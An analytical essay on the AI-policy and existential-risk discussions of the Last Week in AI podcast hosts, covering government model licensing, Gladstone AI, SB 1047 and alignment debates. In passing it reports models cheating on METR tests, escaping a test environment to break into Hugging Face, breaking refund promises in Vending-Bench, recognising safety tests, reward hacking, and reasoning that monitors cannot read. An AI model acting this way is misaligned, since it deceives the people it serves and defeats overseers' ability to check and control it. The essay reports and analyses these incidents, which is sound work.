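In 2026 the US government began to decide who could use new models, a much bigger step than asking for reports. In #241, in April, the hosts discussed Anthropic's choice not to sell its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to the general public. One of them, probably Harris, recalled predicting about five years earlier that labs would soon keep their best models for themselves and a few large partners, and admitted that he had been far too early. The hosts also covered a meeting where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of large banks about the model's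 hacking ability, which helps explain why officials soon wanted a say in who could use new models.

By June, Anthropic was no longer the only one deciding who could use its models. The notes for #249 (Last Week in AI, 2026) reported that the company had cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a government order over alleged jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Ten days later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected companies and agencies. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved organisations, and officials pressed Meta to submit its models for "voluntary" review. The notes for #250 (Last Week in AI, 2026) describe this as an emerging "de facto licensing regime".

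That description seems fair. A company that can't sell a model without official approval in effect needs a license, even if Congress hasn't passed a licensing law. Without such a law, though, the company can't easily tell what standard it has to meet or how to appeal.

The hosts put these stories under Tools & Apps and spent 25 minutes on them, longer than the whole Policy & Safety segment of that episode. They also covered METR's tests in that time, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. The restriction on the model's customers was brief, and OpenAI was selling it more widely by the time investigators named it in the Hugging Face break-in that summer. The break-in began in OpenAI's own testing, which a restriction on customers doesn't cover.

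### Gladstone AI and what listeners hear about it

Harris has a professional interest in almost everything in this part of the show. According to GZERO Media, the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, then a four-person firm about a year old, to write a report on the risks of AI in November 2022. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people and published its action plan in March 2024. *Defense in Depth* warned of risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, including human extinction.

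The plan proposed a new federal agency and a legal ceiling on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Developers would need government permission for models above a lower threshold. The plan also proposed tighter controls on AI chips and recommended that officials consider banning publication of the weights of powerful models. Gregory Allen of CSIS told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling. He was right, but the approvals of June 2026 look much like the permission scheme.

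Harris and his brother Edouard followed it in April 2025 with *America's Superintelligence Project*, about a possible national effort to build AI far beyond human ability. They argued that American labs and data centres were highly vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage, and that the country had to fix this before such a project could work. They discussed these themes on Joe Rogan's podcast the same month. The machine-written summary of the episode in Speak's *#2311* lists time limits on litigation to speed up decisions, and security measures that don't hold back innovation.

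On *Last Week in AI*, Harris answers this sort of criticism only in passing. In episode #188, he said that, as a startup founder, he generally disliked technology regulation. To people who objected to new bureaucracies, he replied that anyone who takes the risks seriously, whether from weapons or from loss of control, has to let the government build the expertise to deal with them. That is a reasonable argument for reporting rules, but it isn't enough to justify a ceiling on training.

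Harris discloses on the podcast that he works for Gladstone. He names the firm when he introduces himself in #174, #231, #232, #233 and #241, and the show notes give a Gladstone address for listeners' emails. Among these transcripts, the only exception is #188, where he introduced himself as a new father. He also brought up the firm while discussing a story in #174, saying that OpenAI's whistleblowers had gone to the press and to companies like Gladstone, "and that was all in our report". He added that he had been briefing people in Congress on the subject.

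He doesn't always tell listeners that he has a policy proposal of his own. In #174 he didn't mention that the State Department had commissioned the report. In #188 he defended compulsory reporting of training runs and attacked Meta for publishing its models, eight months after his firm had recommended requiring government permission for large training runs and possibly banning the publication of weights. He said only that he worked full time in national security. A sentence about the proposal would have helped listeners judge both arguments, and might have strengthened them by showing that he had interviewed 200 people on the subject.

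One listener complained in #174 that the show turned every story about China into one about geopolitics, even when it was covering a research paper. Harris took the criticism well, saying that his work had led him to see the world that way and promising to bring up geopolitics less where it wasn't relevant.

Kurenkov challenges Harris more readily on companies' motives and the military than on spying and sabotage. After Harris criticized OpenAI at length in #174, Kurenkov went straight to the next story. In #241, after an attack on Sam Altman's home, one host, again probably Harris, predicted that foreign governments would start pushing unstable people towards such attacks. He said that this had long happened in environmental groups, and that their funding often turned out to come from China or Russia. He offered no evidence, and Kurenkov didn't ask for any.

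## Where Harris and Kurenkov disagree about the danger

In August 2023, Kurenkov and Harris spent two and a quarter hours discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity instead of covering the news. The published outline of Last Week in AI's *AI and Existential Risk* (2023) lists topics and start times but doesn't summarise either host's answers. They spent 25 minutes on definitions, six on scenarios, twelve on pathways to extinction and six on assumptions before turning to their own positions at 58:45. A 23-minute general debate followed. Later parts dealt with the risk within five years (from 1:37:40) and whether people could control an AGI (from 1:46:50).

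The episode's reading list adds some detail to the argument. Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* sorts dangers by their cause, such as a harmful purpose or a design mistake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a very capable model trained with today's methods could learn to deceive its trainers, develop unintended aims, and seek power to pursue them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* covers how existing AI can make other risks worse, a danger that doesn't require AGI. None of the eight works on the list disputes the danger, so the objections had to come from the hosts.

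The case for worrying about extinction assumes that very capable AI will arrive, that it will be able to do catastrophic damage, that it will act against its developers' wishes or serve people who want to do harm, and that technical safeguards and governments will fail to stop it. In later episodes, Harris leans towards all of these premises. Kurenkov accepts that AI can do serious damage and that alignment matters. They disagree most clearly about whether current progress is the start of a runaway process, which Kurenkov is much less ready to accept. Neither gives a probability of extinction in these later discussions.

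Kurenkov came closest to stating his general position in Last Week in AI's *#170* (June 2024), after a listener asked for less AI doom in a three-star review. He said the show didn't go into doom much, and that everyone should care about alignment and safety, even people without an "X risk kind of mindset". He didn't say whether he had that mindset himself.

### How soon

Episode #170 had "AGI by 2027?" in its title. The question came from *Situational Awareness*, a document of about 160 pages by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired. Kurenkov read out parts of the introduction, called it "pretty dramatic" and asked Harris for his view.

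Harris said that AGI by 2027 or 2028 matched his understanding of what OpenAI expected internally, though OpenAI could be wrong. He thought AI would become a threat comparable to weapons of mass destruction sooner than most people expected, "next year or the year after or three years from now" (2025 to 2027). He also called the document one of the most sober assessments he had read.

Kurenkov didn't dispute Harris's date or offer his own. He said the document was worth a look because many people in the field thought the same way. The hosts differed more in tone here than on the facts. OpenAI's expectations are mixed evidence, because its staff see unreleased models but the company raises money on the promise of AGI.

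Harris's emphasis may have shifted by then. When he discussed GPT-4 and existential risk in SuperDataScience's *SDS 668* in 2023, the host introduced Gladstone as "an AI Safety Company". In #170 Harris called it a national security company, and most of his comments on Aschenbrenner were about foreign governments stealing from the labs.

Harris and Kurenkov disagreed about speed in Last Week in AI's episode of 16 February 2026, though the attributions again rest on context. OpenAI had said that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Some people called this recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Kurenkov called it a "nothing burger". He said the model had sped up the researchers' work but hadn't made its successor any smarter. Harris agreed that the evidence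 was fuzzy, but warned that people could keep saying this until the last feedback loop suddenly closed.

Harris and Kurenkov can both be right. Suppose AI does half the work of building a new model, 100 times faster than people would. People still do the other half at the old speed, so the whole job goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the job goes about nine times as fast, and if it does everything, 100 times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last 10%, so modest help today is weak evidence against a jump later. But this calculation leaves out the time spent waiting for chips and experiments, and Harris himself mentioned that hardware makes self-improvement hard to measure.

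The hosts disagreed less about METR's measure of progress, which estimates how long a task can get, in human working time, before a model succeeds only half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was six and a half hours, with a range of 3 to 17. Harris went through the usual objections, including that very long tasks normally need several people, then said the doubling time seemed to have dropped from seven months to about four. After a year, the estimate would reach 21 hours at the old rate and 52 at the new one. The hosts agreed that the trend was real, even if the exact numbers weren't reliable.

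According to Last Week in AI, episode #253 in July 2026 ended with *AIDE²: The First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The show notes describe the evidence as early, but it is directly relevant to Kurenkov's objection.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 still has a year to run. The five-year period the hosts discussed in 2023 ends in August 2028, about 21 months from now. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the worry, since people who expect the danger to come from far more capable models would expect the early years to be the safest.

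### How much damage

Harris was most certain about hacking. In #170 the hosts covered a paper on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The researchers built a team of GPT-4 agents, with one to plan, one to manage and several that specialized in different kinds of attack. They tested the team on 15 real flaws without describing them to the agents. Given five attempts at each, the team succeeded 53% of the time. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given a description of each.

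Harris was struck by how long this ability had gone unnoticed, given that GPT-4 was about 18 months old, OpenAI's testers had spent months on it, and hundreds of millions of people had used it. He said the debate over whether language models would be able to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack was "sort of over", and he expected them to be able to do so within a couple of years. Kurenkov stressed that the flaws were real and repeated that people didn't have to believe in doom to be concerned.

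Exploiting about eight of 15 flaws is far from causing a catastrophe, so Harris's conclusion went well beyond the paper. But he forecast the direction well. By September 2026, according to Last Week in AI's notes for #256, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which meant finding and exploiting real zero-days. Its models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer. The hacking ability arrived roughly on Harris's schedule, but no attack on the scale he feared had followed.

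A paper discussed in the February 2026 episode gave some support to his point about hidden abilities. Researchers adjusted only 13 numbers in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and got about 90% of the reasoning performance that full training would give. Harris took this as more evidence that such training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. It seems to have been Kurenkov who added that harder tests need more than 13. The paper was about reasoning, not hacking, but it gives a reason to doubt that early tests find everything a model can do.

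### Bad aims or bad work

Near the end of the 2023 episode, the hosts spent four minutes on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that a model's training objective matches what its developers want. Inner alignment means that the model learns to pursue that objective, rather than some other aim that earned the same rewards in training.

Suppose a company rewards a support chatbot for closing complaints, and it closes them without solving anything. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the company rewarded the wrong thing. A better objective would fix it. Now suppose developers reward an agent for getting the coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the far right of the level. The agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. On a level with the coin on the left, it would then run the wrong way. This is a failure of inner alignment, and a better objective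 would not fix it, because the developers already rewarded what they wanted.

In February 2026 the hosts discussed a paper from Anthropic, *The Hot Mess of AI*, which suggests that many failures come from neither problem. The researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and compared the mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a systematic error, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong aim. A model whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next is inconsistent. The paper measures this as "incoherence":

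incoherence = error due to inconsistency ÷ total error

Models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but no better or even worse on hard ones. Kurenkov said the model isn't evil and just becomes bad at things, and he described this kind of misalignment as more "an inability to do what it is supposed to". Harris largely agreed. He thought the paper challenged the assumption that bigger models would become more coherent. He also thought future accidents might look more like chaos than like a machine single-mindedly pursuing a bad goal.

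That reading is reassuring about intentions, but incoherence is only the share of errors that aren't systematic. Suppose an old model makes 40 mistakes in 100 attempts, 20 of them systematic, and a new one makes 10, two of them systematic. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the new model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The two systematic mistakes could still be the dangerous ones.

A story from earlier in the same episode also points the other way, because the better model was less chaotic but more dishonest. In a test called Vending-Bench, models run a simulated vending-machine business. An older model might try to restock before a delivery had arrived, get an error message and threaten its supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention". Claude Opus 4.6 behaved this way much less and finished with an average of over $8,000, but it sometimes promised customers refunds and didn't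 pay them. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this looks like a problem of outer alignment. One simulated market can't settle the matter, but Kurenkov, who was probably the host describing the refunds, didn't connect them with his reading of the Anthropic paper a few minutes later.

The Hugging Face break-in fits his reading even less well, because it took considerable competence. It fits better with another of his comments on the paper, that its practical lesson was to worry more about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want.

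### Whether people can keep control

Harris can be optimistic about technical fixes. In #170 he was excited about "short-circuiting", a method from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model and a clever prompt can get it out. The researchers instead trained the model so that its internal activity became random on a set of dangerous prompts and stayed the same on a set of harmless ones. The model then becomes incoherent when someone asks how to make a bioweapon, but keeps its other skills.

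Harris said the method greatly reduced the success of attacks and could treat the problem as well as diagnose it. His only doubt was whether it would hold for a superintelligent system, where "all bets are off". Kurenkov found it exciting too. Harris then said the problem was becoming one of policy, because somebody had to make sure every lab used such methods.

Three months later, in Last Week in AI's *#182* (2024), Harris was the doubter. The paper was about safeguards meant to survive after a company publishes its model's weights, when anyone can retrain the model. The researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model to remove the safeguards, and trained the model to resist. Harris said this worked better than earlier methods but didn't quite live up to the paper's hype. It failed against attacks the researchers hadn't thought of, and was weak against attacks that retrain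 only a few of a model's parameters. He added that somebody will eventually find a new attack on a published model. He has also corrected his own talking points. He used to impress lawyers with GPT-4's score in the top 10% on the bar exam, but in #170 he went through research that put it nearer the 69th percentile.

By February 2026 Harris had a more basic worry, that safety tests no longer measured how models really behave. He said the testers at Apollo Research had little confidence in their results for Opus 4.6 because the model was so good at recognising a test. This fits poorly with the idea, which the hosts discussed later in the same episode, that models fail mainly through incoherence, because a model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test is being quite consistent.

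The incidents of summer 2026 bear on control more than on any other premise. According to the show notes, which list only topics, the hosts discussed the break-in in #253, then the bill it had prompted in Congress for an AI "kill switch" and a letter in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to help pace AI progress. The escape supports Harris's side, since the system that got out of the test environment was not a superintelligence. But according to a headline in the notes, a human mistake at OpenAI was also to blame, and the company's much faster response to another escape in September suggests that better monitoring can help.

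Monitoring may also become harder. According to the notes for #256, Astra's design raised concern because some of its reasoning happens in internal numbers instead of text. People and other AI systems can check written reasoning for signs of trouble, but not numbers they don't know how to interpret.

### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, raised the question of whether governments will step in. It would have required safety tests for large AI models. The hosts spent about 30 minutes on it across four episodes that August and September, going by the start times in Last Week in AI's show notes. The stories included a warning from Fei-Fei Li, the "godmother of AI", that the bill would harm American AI, changes that weakened it on advice from Anthropic, and Elon Musk's support for it.

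When the legislature passed the bill, the hosts disagreed about politics rather than danger. In #182, Kurenkov expected Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, because Newsom and most of the bill's supporters were Democrats. Harris looked up a prediction market, which put the chance at 38%, and mentioned heavy lobbying by technology companies. Kurenkov then took back part of what he had said, adding that Newsom wouldn't want to anger an industry so important to California. Harris also complained of inflated rhetoric "in all directions", especially false claims about what the bill did.

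Newsom vetoed the bill. Harris missed the episode that covered the veto, #185, and Gavin Purcell stood in as guest host. A year later California passed a related law, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety and security processes, according to Last Week in AI's notes for #222 (2025). Harris was also away when the podcast covered it. State Senator Scott Wiener was behind both bills, and Lawfare discussed what he had learned from the first defeat. This is mixed evidence on whether governments will act in time. California did act, but it took another year and required disclosure instead of testing.

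### What Kurenkov worries about

Harris worries about more than extinction. According to the quotations that accompany Last Week in AI's transcript, he said in early 2026 that nobody at the frontier of AI trusted it near their own children.

In the same set of quotations, Kurenkov is the one worried about state power. In the discussion of "authoritarian lockdown", he said a government wouldn't need many guns if it knew exactly who was plotting against it. In another episode that winter, according to Last Week in AI, he said the United States was "sliding towards authoritarianism and the end of democracy". Some listeners objected to the politics, and on 16 February he promised it wouldn't become a regular part of the show.

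Harris's fears about state power mostly concern China, while Kurenkov was talking about his own government. Unlike in most accounts of extinction, the AI in Kurenkov's scenario doesn't have to be smarter than people or have aims of its own, and it can do exactly what its users ask.
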